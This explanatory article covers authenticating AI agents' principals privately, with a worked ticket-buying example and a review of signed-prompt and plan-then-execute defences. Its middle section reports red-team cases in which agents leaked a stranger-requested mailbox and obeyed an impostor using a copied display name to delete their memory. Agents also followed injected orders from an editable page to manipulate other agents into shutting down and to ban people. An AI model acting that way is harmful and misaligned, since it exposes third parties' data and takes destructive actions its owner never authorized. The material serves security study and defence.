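# How people can prove authority to AI agents while keeping personal information private

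## What has to be proved, to whom, and what can leak

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending mail or buying things. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Services are the websites, companies and other agents that receive its requests and must decide whether to honour them. In delegation, the principal gives the agent limited authority while the two keep separate identities, as with a power of attorney.

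An AI agent has to check whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, and a service has to check whether a person authorized the agent's request. People usually prove their authority by identifying themselves, whether by logging in, sending a passport scan or typing in a card number. This reveals far more than the agent or service needs, and because the same name or number appears at many services, it lets strangers link records that would otherwise stay separate. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on ways to prove a claim while revealing less, and standards bodies and companies have begun to adapt some of them for agents.

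In practice, people commonly hand their own passwords to agents, as Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A shop may then struggle to tell the agent from its owner. Only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, according to a figure cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that open a service's programming interface to anyone with a copy, and the rest let agents inherit the logins of human staff.

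### The agent's check and the service's check

An agent reads a lot of text during a task, and only some of it comes from its principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Documents, search results and similar material count as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note that the email contains them but not simply obey them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks messages for much the same purpose, with system messages first, followed by the developer's, the user's, and then anything a tool returns, such as the text of a web page.

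Both companies decide how much to trust text largely by the channel it came through, so anyone who types into the user's channel is trusted as the user. Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, but a model that has only the text has little way to check them. In a group chat, an impostor may need only the owner's display name to pass as the owner.

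Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. Each user has a secret key, and the gateway treats the sender of the last message verified with such a key as the active user, regardless of what the agent software reports. The agent software has its own token (a short piece of data that a program presents to gain access), which never represents a user.

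The service has a different problem, because it has no access to this conversation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists what a service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the action needs. To identify the user, the paper's framework ties each delegation to the digital identity of the person who granted it, even if that is only an email account. Many services could work with less information about who the user is.

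Passing one check does not help with the other. If an impostor persuades an agent to order a laptop, the agent can present its owner's genuine delegation, the shop will accept it, and the owner will be billed. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines the two checks in one procedure. Software on the user's side drafts a credential, a statement that others can check, naming the agent, the user, the task and the permissions. The credential is signed only after the software uses biometrics to confirm that the person at the device is the agent's owner.

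### Maya's ticket

Maya lives in Utrecht. She tells her agent to buy one concert ticket for under €60 at the residents' discount, from a seller that allows one ticket per person. She has an account with a payment firm, and the city has given her a digital credential that records where she lives.

Maya's request is clearer than most because it names a price and a quantity. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives a vaguer example, "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and does not specify who may see the traveller's identity documents. But Maya still has not said whether the €60 includes the booking fee, whether a non-refundable ticket will do, or what the agent may show the seller to get the discount. A person or program has to turn her request into limits that a machine can enforce.

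The purchase involves four claims that people often run together:

- This is a particular person. The payment firm has to connect the order to Maya's account and to nobody else's.
- This is some unique person. The seller wants to stop one buyer from taking fifty tickets, so it has to know that a real person is behind the order and that the same person has not bought already. It does not have to know which person.
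- This person may do this. Utrecht residents may have the discount, and Maya's agent may spend up to €60 of her money.
- This person agreed to this action. Maya wants this ticket at this price.

Authentication is checking who is asking, and authorization is deciding whether they may have what they ask for. Maya's name does not prove that she has only one account, since she could open three under different spellings. Proving that she is a unique person would not show that she has a right to the discount, since tourists are unique people too. Even a right to the discount does not show that she wants to go to the concert.

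*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) argues that authentication or delegation may be necessary for a request to be authorized, but that neither is enough. A grant usually covers a broad class of actions, while whether one request is permissible can still depend on its target, its timing and which version of the rules applies. For example, Maya's agent might have standing permission to buy tickets, but that should not allow it to buy a €58 ticket an hour after she changed her mind. The paper also separates evidence that a request was permissible from evidence of what the software did afterwards.

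Agreement is the hardest of the four claims to establish. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a system in which a person reads a plain-language draft of the agent's mandate and signs it with a passkey, a secret key that her device keeps and uses only with her approval. The signature is good evidence that she accepted the terms, though it can't show that she read them. The narrower the terms, the closer this comes to agreement to a particular purchase. Asking her again before each purchase would come closer still, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people whose agents keep interrupting them learn to click "allow" without looking.

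With the claims apart, it is easier to say what each party needs.

| Party | Needs to establish | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's agent | The instruction came from Maya; the concert, the ceiling of €60, the limit of one ticket | Her card number, her birth date |
| The seller | The buyer lives in Utrecht; this person has not already bought a ticket; the agent may place the order; the money will arrive | Her name, street address, birth date and account details |
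| The payment firm | The account holder agreed to pay this seller this amount | Where she lives, whether she gets a discount, how many tickets she has bought |

None of them needs her passport, her purchases elsewhere, or anything else she has told her agent. The payment firm already knows her name because she has an account there, but the sale doesn't require the firm to share it with the seller. The agent doesn't need her card number either. In an example from South and colleagues, a traveller booking a flight could paste card details into the agent's prompt and ask it to respect a budget, but it is safer to authorize the agent at a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit itself.

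The one-ticket rule is awkward because the seller has to recognize Maya if she comes back but doesn't need to know who she is. A login is a crude solution. Cryptographers have a neater one called a nullifier, a one-time value that reveals repeated use without identifying the user.

### Three kinds of privacy loss

The most obvious loss is disclosure, when somebody learns a fact about Maya that the transaction did not require. If she proves her residence with a scan of her identity card, the seller also gets her birth date and photograph. Facts can also leak indirectly. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an internet standard for credentials that reveal only part of their contents, gives the example of a vaccine credential from a drug rehabilitation centre. Revealing the vaccination is harmless, but the issuer's name suggests that the holder may have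 a substance use disorder.

Maya can also lose privacy when separate disclosures are linked, even if each one was reasonable. Suppose she shows one shop her birth date and another her postal code. If both shops also receive the same account number or credential, they can combine the two facts, and so can anyone who gets hold of their databases after a breach. Unlinkability means that two uses of a credential cannot be recognized as coming from the same person. How well it protects Maya depends on the size of her anonymity set, the group of people among whom she cannot be told apart. If only four Utrecht residents ever buy tickets through agents, her anonymity set has four members.

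The issuer may also learn where Maya uses her credential. If the seller contacted the city at each sale to ask about revocation, that is, whether the city had cancelled her credential early, the city could compile a list of the concerts she goes to. It could also learn about them afterwards from a seller who passes on what Maya presented. Fett and colleagues point out that the seller may have little choice, because a government that issues credentials might also have the power to order businesses to report their use. Hiding facts about Maya from the seller does not prevent either kind of tracking.

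### Threats

- In impersonation, an attacker poses as the principal, either to the agent or to a service. An agent that logs in with its owner's password impersonates the owner as well, with permission; *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this with true delegation, where the token names both the user and the agent.
- In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Maya's credentials are genuine throughout, and the attacker makes her agent misuse them.
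- Replay means presenting a genuine past authorization again, or in a setting it was not meant for. A dishonest ticket seller might forward Maya's proof of residence to another shop and collect a discount there.
- Theft of a credential means copying it, or the secret key that goes with it. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, and NIST notes that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.
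- Lending or selling a credential differs from theft in that the holder helps. Maya could let a ticket tout use her proof of residence for a fee, and a secret that only she controls is no defence when she is willing to use it for him.

### The cryptographic tools

A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. Maya keeps the private key on her phone and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The phone computes a signature from a message and her private key, and anyone can use her public key to check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes €60 to €600 in the signed message, the check fails. A successful check shows that whoever controls the private key signed exactly this message. Someone still has to vouch that the key belongs to Maya. The signature also does not stop anybody from presenting the same signed message twice, so signers include an expiry time, the intended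 recipient, and a nonce, which is a value the recipient accepts only once.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same digest. Computing a digest is easy, but nobody can feasibly work back from it to an unpredictable input, or find a second input with the same digest.

Signatures make digital credentials possible. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024), from W3C, the consortium that sets standards for the web, describes three roles. An issuer, such as a university, signs a statement about someone. The holder, in this case the graduate, keeps it, perhaps in a wallet app on a phone. A verifier, such as an employer's computer system, checks it. In Maya's case, the city is the issuer, Maya is the holder and the ticket seller is the verifier. Once the seller has the city's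 public key, it can check the signature without contacting the city.

An ordinary signature covers the whole document, so Maya could not black out her birth date without breaking it. Selective disclosure, showing some of the facts in a credential while hiding the rest, gets round this, and the method that Fett and colleagues standardize does it with salted hashes. A salt is a random string that the issuer picks afresh for every fact. Say the city wants to certify two facts about Maya. Its software computes

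digest 1 = H(salt 1, "city", "Utrecht")

digest 2 = H(salt 2, "birth date", "1991-03-14")

where H is the hash function. The city signs a document that contains the two digests, an expiry date and Maya's public key, but neither of the facts. It sends her the signed document together with both salts and both facts. To claim the discount, Maya's wallet passes on the signed document, salt 1 and the words "city" and "Utrecht". The seller checks the city's signature, computes the hash for itself and finds the result in the document. Digest 2 is in there too, but to the seller it is noise.

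The salt prevents the seller from working out the birth date from its hash. A century has about 36,500 days, so without a salt the seller could hash every plausible birth date in a moment and see which one matched. The standard recommends a salt of at least 128 random bits, which means about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts for each date.

The document includes Maya's public key to protect against theft and replay. The seller sends a nonce, and Maya's phone signs it along with the seller's name and a hash of what she is presenting. A thief who copied the credential but not the private key cannot produce that signature, and another shop would see that the signature was meant for a different seller. This protection works only if the seller requires the signature. Otherwise, an attacker can remove it and present the credential alone.

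Salted hashes protect well against disclosure but poorly against the other two losses. Each time Maya uses the credential, she hands over the same digests and city signature, which identify it as surely as a serial number would, even if she reveals no facts. The city can issue a batch of credentials with different salts and keys, so that she uses a new one for each seller. Sellers then can't match the credentials they receive. But the city made every credential in the batch and can recognize any that a seller sends back. Fett and colleagues state that no salted-hash scheme can prevent this. A smaller limitation is that Maya can't prove she is over 18 without showing her birth date, unless the city certified that she is over 18 as a separate fact.

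A person can reveal still less by not showing the signed document at all. One way to do this is with blind signatures, which an issuer makes without seeing what it signs. Another is with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. In a textbook example, a colour-blind friend suspects that two balls, one red and one green, are identical. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly. Someone who can't tell the balls apart has to guess, with an even chance of being right each time, so the chance of being right in all of twenty rounds is about one in a million. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

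Software does the same for statements about data. Maya's phone would prove that she holds a credential that lists Utrecht as her home and has a valid signature from the city, without sending the credential or its signature. Each proof uses fresh randomness, so neither the sellers nor the city could match two proofs by a shared string, but her network address or the timing of her purchases might still identify her.

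Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández warn that if the statement being proved is not tied to the person asking, someone else can reuse the proof. A valid proof can also authorize a purchase that Maya never asked for if the statement is not tied to the request.

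## Agents that obeyed people posing as their owners

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's messaging apps, email and files. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Agents of Chaos*. They call the person who sets up and controls an agent its owner, which makes the owner the agent's principal. Everyone else who talks to it is a non-owner.

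Each of the six agents ran day and night on its own virtual machine, which kept it off the researchers' personal computers. It could send email, run any command on its machine, and rewrite its own instructions, which OpenClaw stores as text files and feeds to the model at every turn. Both owners and non-owners contacted the agents by email and through Discord, a chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

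### Requests from strangers

Some of the researchers made requests without posing as anyone. One asked Doug and Mira, two agents owned by a man named Andy, to list directories, create files and transfer data. The agents did most of this without involving Andy, even when the task made no obvious sense and didn't benefit him. When another researcher asked Doug to set up a meeting with Andy, Doug refused but gave out Andy's private email address.

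Ash leaked much more. Aditya, a researcher with no authority over Ash, had sent it an email that arrived empty. He raised this on Discord, rejected every fix Ash proposed, accused it of violating privacy and said time was running out. Then he asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, saying he could work faster from a list. Ash sent him 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text as well, Ash sent the contents of nine emails unrelated to him.

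In another test, the researchers planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in Jarvis's mailbox. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, but disclosed everything when the same person asked for the full email.

Whether the agents refused a request depended mostly on how harmful it looked, and much less on who made it. Apparent harm is a poor guide to authority, because a mailbox's owner and a snoop can ask for the same list in the same words.

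### One false name in two channels

The clearest case of impersonation also involved Ash, whose owner was called Chris. A non-owner kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to deal with him further and told him such matters were for Chris. The non-owner then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel.

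Discord users can change their display names, but each account's user ID stays the same. Ash noticed that the new "Chris" had the same user ID as the person it had just turned away, and refused again.

The attacker then opened a private channel with Ash, still under the false name, and this time Ash obeyed him. He told it to shut down and delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, personality and records of the people it had dealt with. He also gave it a new name and reassigned administrative access.

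The attacker had the wrong user ID in both channels, and Ash ran on the same model in both, but the model received different text. In the first channel, the conversation included the attacker's earlier requests, so the model could match the new "Chris" to them. The private channel started with an empty history and none of Ash's earlier suspicions, so the model relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation.

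The model had therefore improvised the ID check from the conversation rather than followed a system rule, and an attacker could avoid the check by starting a new conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's user ID alongside the display name in the agent's standing instructions, so that the model can compare a sender's ID with it in any channel.

An attacker can gain a lot by passing as the owner. In a separate test, a researcher spent more than an hour pressing Ash to leave the Discord server, and it repeatedly agreed to go. Chris then told Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Another researcher later used the false-name trick to report a made-up emergency, claiming that a man was trying to harm Chris. She ordered Ash to email the warning to its whole contact list. Ash did so, and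 within minutes worried participants were asking her about it.

A stable user ID identifies an account but doesn't show who is using it. The researchers tested this limit with two agents, Doug and Mira. One researcher emailed both agents from his personal address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him, but they confirmed their view by asking Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy. A thief in control of the account would also have said yes. If Andy had really lost the account, he would have needed another way to prove his identity.

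The researcher also offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug rejected these because the person making the claim would control the evidence. That was sensible, but it would also lock out a real owner. An owner who wants to be able to regain access has to arrange a method with the agent in advance.

### Orders from a shared document

Negev, another non-owner, proposed writing a "constitution" with Ash for running the Discord server. The text was on a public web page that Negev could edit, and Ash saved a link to the page in its memory file, which carries information from one session to the next. Negev could then give Ash new orders by changing the page.

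Negev did this by adding "holidays", each with its own customs. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it emailed Flux to try to do so. Negev also added a table of banned members with a reason beside each name, and Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. Ash also gave the link to another agent without being asked.

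Ash refused about half the time when Negev told it to read the constitution and act on it. After a refusal, Negev reworded the entry, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

This attack was a form of prompt injection. Checking user IDs would have done little to stop it, since the orders came from a page that Ash had already saved as its own rules. The page's content changed while its address stayed the same. Ash's software could have detected every later edit if it had kept a hash of the agreed version. If it had accepted only text signed by Chris, it would have rejected Negev's constitution from the start.

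### How often such attacks succeed

The experiment shows that these attacks can work, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, for which a single example is enough, and they state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. Several researchers tried to impersonate Chris and failed before one of them succeeded through a private channel. The team did not document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

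The comparison between models is also weak, because the email leak, the false-name attack and the constitution attack all targeted Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. The agents that ran on Claude might have done better or worse. When a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, even though they ran on the same model.

A later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), measures a related weakness by testing attacks that make a model mistake the source of a piece of text. Since a model may refuse a task simply because it is malicious, the paper uses as a baseline how often each model accepts the same task directly from the user. One attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. An attacker who only copies a name on Discord may succeed less often, since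 these attacks used text written to exploit the weakness. Still, the results suggest that the February cases were more than a quirk of one immature product.

### The maintainers' objection

OpenClaw's developers objected that the researchers had used the software in a way it was not built for. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, made this argument in a conference talk, *State of the Claw* (Steinberger, 2026). According to the organizer's summary, he said that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner and that an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. He disputed demonstrations that ignore this advice or deliberately expand an agent's privileges. In Video Highlight's summary of the talk, he criticizes *Agents of Chaos* by name.

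OpenClaw's own documentation takes the same position. Its *Security trust model* supports one operator, or a team whose members trust one another, for each gateway (the program that connects the agent to its messaging channels). It doesn't support sharing an agent among people who may be hostile to one another, and it warns that anyone who can message an agent that has tools shares the agent's authority to use them. Earlier guidance described a "single-user, personal-assistant model", but OpenClaw now also supports group chats if the participants trust each other.

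In the online version of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues largely concede the point about the set-up. They write that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which include not giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. The set-up section of the first preprint, from 23 February, discloses the unrestricted access to the machine but doesn't mention those recommendations.

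So the objection is strong for the first group of cases. If everybody who can message an agent shares its authority, then Doug and Mira were working as documented when they listed files for a stranger, and the mistake was letting the stranger message them. The objection is weaker for the case where someone posed as Chris. An agent that obeys only one person still has to recognize that person, and OpenClaw had trouble with this even outside the laboratory.

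OpenClaw lets owners keep an allowlist of people whose messages the agent should accept. In June 2026, IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* reported five flaws that let outsiders bypass it. The software recognized trusted users by display name, so an attacker could take control of the agent by adopting a trusted user's name. The maintainers had quickly patched the problem in the Telegram integration, where it was first found, but it persisted in other integrations. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* lists the affected channels as Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. Philip Garabandic, a security engineer, found the five flaws with an AI tool that searched for repeats of OpenClaw's earlier vulnerabilities.

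For example, Alice might run an OpenClaw agent in her company's Slack workspace and put "alice" on its allowlist. A colleague could then change his display name to "alice" and send the agent a direct message. OpenClaw would look up the sender's current name, find it on the list and give him Alice's access. He would need only an ordinary account in the workspace and a good guess at the name. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49027 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026) rates the Slack flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity and lists every version before 2026.5.3 as affected.

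This was ordinary code that compared two strings, yet it failed in the same way as the language model in Ash's private channel. Alice had followed Steinberger's recommendation to restrict who could give her agent instructions. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to be able to reach the agent through an affected channel, and the allowlist had to contain a name he could copy. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *OpenClaw*, says that the flaw does not change their model of trusted operators. That is fair, because the model describes whom an owner should trust, but it can't protect her if the software mistakes somebody else for a person she trusts.

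The maintainers fixed the flaws by matching permanent user IDs. An owner who still wants to match Slack names has to turn on a setting called "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching", as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* explains. The maintainers had already partly switched to user IDs after an earlier Discord flaw, in which OpenClaw could simplify two different names into the same allowlist entry. Version 2026.2.22 fixed that flaw by making the software use user IDs instead of names where it could find them, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) records.

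Matching IDs against a list that contained only Chris would have kept messages from the person posing as Chris from reaching Ash's model, but it would not have stopped Negev's constitution from working once Ash had saved the link.

### What a model can judge from text

The companies that train language models give them rules about whom to obey. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks messages by source as part of a "chain of command". OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

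In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to scrutinize requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. This makes sense when nobody can verify the sender, because an impostor who asks for extra caution usually does little damage. Under the constitution, if another AI agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, which may be false.

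Such rules help when the channel reveals something about the sender, but they can't distinguish Chris from an impostor when both send Discord messages to the same agent. The model can still notice that a request is destructive or contradicts what the owner said earlier, and it can recognize a crude fake. One of the February researchers sent an agent invented configuration commands and tags that supposedly switched off its safety rules, and the agent rejected more than fourteen variations. But a good impostor's messages may contain nothing that shows the sender isn't Chris.

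Asking questions doesn't necessarily help an agent verify who someone is. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user claims to be the model's developer and the model correctly replies that it can't verify the claim. The user then asks it to devise a test for developers. The model makes up the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, marks the replies and declares the user verified. It has no record of the developer to check the answers against, so the test measures only how well the user can imitate a developer.

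Even a genuine user ID can fail to prevent impersonation if it reaches the model as text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to Slack. The connecting software passed each Slack message to the agent as text, under a header with the sender's name and ID. An attacker could see this format and imitate it to make part of his own message look like a separate one from the administrator. When the user asked for a summary of the channel, the agent attributed the attacker's words to the administrator. The paper also confirms attacks that made ChatGPT and Claude name the wrong sender for an email.

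This weakens the suggestion to write the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, because the model would still be comparing it with text an attacker may have influenced. Shapira and colleagues themselves argue that a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and therefore can't reliably authenticate either. Steinberger is more optimistic about stronger models, which he says have become better at handling web pages and emails marked as untrusted. Something still has to mark them correctly, and ordinary software can do that before the model reads anything. OpenClaw also recommends first deciding who may talk to the agent, then limiting what it can do, and assuming that someone will manipulate the model anyway.

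Requiring spoken commands would not solve the problem, because software can clone a voice from a recording, and many people have put recordings of themselves online. An agent that accepted its owner's voice as proof would also obey a good copy, and the owner could not change her voice afterwards as she could a password.

### The privacy cost of a stable ID

The failures in the February experiment were also privacy failures. The 124 email records exposed people who had written to Ash's address but had no say in whom it obeyed. A better check on the sender would have protected them. Checking a platform's user ID is easy, and it doesn't require the owner to show the agent a passport or photograph, either of which could end up in the agent's memory files and leak.

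The check works because Chris's user ID stays the same when he changes his display name. But this also means that anyone who obtains the logs of two agents he instructs through the same Discord account can see that they have the same owner, even if he used a different name with each. If he changed his name to get away from someone who was harassing him, an old log with his ID in it would help that person find him again.

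The platform learns more than the agent does. It assigned the ID to the owner's account and carries the messages, so it can record when the owner gives instructions and to which agent. It also controls whom the agent treats as its owner. If the platform suspends the account, the agent stops recognizing the owner, and if it lets a thief recover the account, the agent will obey the thief.

To buy Maya's ticket, her agent only needs to verify that the instruction came from the person who set it up. She could prove that by signing her messages with a key she uses only for this agent.

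## Signing instructions so that software can check who gave them

If Maya's phone signs her instructions, ordinary software can reject an impostor's message before the language model reads it. But Maya signs only her own request, which is to buy one concert ticket for under €60. Her agent writes the instructions for searching for the concert, opening sellers' pages, filling in an order and paying. The software that carries out these instructions needs a way to check whether they stay within her request.

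### How permissions pass from one instruction to the next

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose a method they call authenticated prompts. A prompt in their sense is any instruction, whether the user types it or the agent derives it from an earlier one. Each prompt is a record with five parts:

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

The text is the instruction itself, the id identifies the record, the parent is the instruction it came from, and the policy lists what it permits. The last part, σ, is a signature over the rest:

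σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K_agent)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, and K_agent is the agent's private key.

When Maya makes her request, the agent's software creates a root prompt, which has no parent. The prompt's policy combines her permissions, the rules of the organization running the system and any restrictions she adds. The software signs this record with the agent's key, not Maya's, so the signature shows that the software recorded the request. The evidence that Maya made it is still her login. A thief who logged in with her password would also get a properly signed root prompt. Her phone could close this gap by signing the root prompt.

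Each instruction the agent derives gets its own record, with the id, text and signature of both its parent and the root. A checker can follow the parent links back one step at a time, or compare any step directly with Maya's original words. Since a record includes only these two ancestors, it doesn't grow as the chain gets longer.

A derived instruction can add restrictions but never remove them. A policy consists of a list of allowed resources, a list of denied ones, and constraints such as a spending limit. For each new instruction, the software computes

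allowed = allowed by the parent ∩ allowed by the tool ∩ allowed by the organization

denied = denied by the parent ∪ denied by the tool ∪ denied by the organization

and keeps the strictest version of every constraint. Suppose Maya allows sellers A, B and C and sets a limit of €60. The purchasing tool works with B, C and D up to €500, and the company that runs her agent has approved A, B and D up to €100. The instruction "buy the ticket" can then use only seller B and spend at most €60.

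An intersection can't add anything to a parent's list, and a union can't remove anything from one. Rajagopalan and Rao apply this at every step to prove that no chain of derived instructions can regain a permission that the root prompt denied, whatever the model writes.

An ordinary program at each tool enforces the policy. It looks up the agent's public key in a registry, verifies the signature on the call and combines the policies again. It refuses the call if the target is on the denied list or missing from the allowed one. Calls also carry a sequence number that has to match the agent's current state, so a replayed call fails because its number is out of date. A chain of hashes protects the agent's record of earlier calls and results:

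Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ signature on the call ‖ result)

Changing an old result would change every hash after it, which exposes the tampering.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. These results are weaker evidence than they sound, because the paper describes only one representative attack per category, gives no number of attempts and leaves the full evaluation to an appendix. In its worked examples of planted instructions, the attacker tries to get a file of credentials, but the policy already denies access to that file. Rajagopalan and Rao also acknowledge that the signatures and policies "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". An optional layer uses a language model to score how far each step has drifted from the original request, but the score is only advisory.

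### Other things to sign

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) proposes attaching a list of permissions and a public key to each request. Software on the user's device sets the permissions according to circumstances, such as whether she has entered a password or given a fingerprint in the last five minutes. The server, which holds the matching private key, checks that nobody has altered the permissions, then compares them with each action the model proposes before carrying it out. It does not check whether anyone has altered the wording of the request.

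The framework in *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) protects a prompt's wording by computing a hash from the prompt's origin, content and metadata, and checking it before the model reads the prompt. Neelou and colleagues liken this to HMAC, a common method for authenticating web requests in which the sender and recipient share a secret key and mix it into the hash. If the hash didn't depend on a secret, an attacker who changed the text could compute a new one, but the framework doesn't specify who holds a key. Its other protections include instructions to the model to distrust marked text, and Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret these differently.

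AI companies already sign some data, but mostly to authenticate their own models. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that two of four vendors sign parts of a model's output or its tool calls. Anthropic, for instance, signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that its servers can recognize them when a developer sends them back, but this signature is not evidence that Maya asked for anything.

### The confused deputy

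Suppose Maya signs her request herself, and her agent's software verifies the signature. The agent then opens an approved seller's page, where a dishonest reseller has planted an instruction in a listing. The model reads Maya's request and the listing as one stream of text, follows the planted instruction, and buys a €59 ticket to a concert she has never heard of.

Every check passes because Maya's signature is genuine, the order traces back to her request, the seller is on the list, and the price is under €60. The signature proves who sent the request, but it can't show which text led the model to choose that ticket. If the agent had tried to spend €600, the policy would have stopped it. Signing and inherited limits can therefore cap Maya's loss, but they don't ensure that the agent does what she wanted.

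Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. A program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Inherited limits do stop some versions of the problem. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the caller but can't detect that the planted text caused the request. Under Rajagopalan and Rao's rules, the finance agent would have inherited the read-only limit, and the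 payment would have failed. Maya's case is harder because her agent has to buy something.

Some authors use the term for a different failure, in which the requester is genuine but lacks permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers. Signed requests help a lot with this failure, because the software can check who is asking and apply that person's permissions instead of the agent's.

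Maya can't count on the model to ignore planted instructions. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs, combining 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios. A substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded, models rarely refused explicitly, and greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

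### Making the plan before reading

A more reliable remedy is to let only the authenticated request determine what the agent does, and to treat everything it reads later as data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict form of this principle, that untrusted text an agent has read must be unable to trigger any consequential action, and describes six ways to build agents around it.

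In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Maya's agent might plan to search three sellers for a named concert, order one ticket, pay, and save the ticket to her phone. A planted instruction can't add a step that emails her contacts, because the software runs only the steps in the plan. However, the instruction can still change the content of a step. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss, and text planted in the calendar can change what the email says but not who receives it.

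The dual LLM pattern, credited to Simon Willison, uses two models to limit this. A privileged model makes the plan and uses the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads all the untrusted text. When the quarantined model finds a price on the seller's page, ordinary software stores it under a label such as PRICE. The privileged model receives only the label, so an instruction planted in the text never reaches the model that could act on it.

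In a stricter version, the privileged model writes a short program and ordinary software runs it. Maya's program could require the concert's name to match her request exactly, accept only a number as the price, and stop if the total with fees exceeds €60. The planted instruction could then no longer send her to the wrong concert. The listing might still give a false price that would pass these checks, so the payment software also has to check the amount the seller charges.

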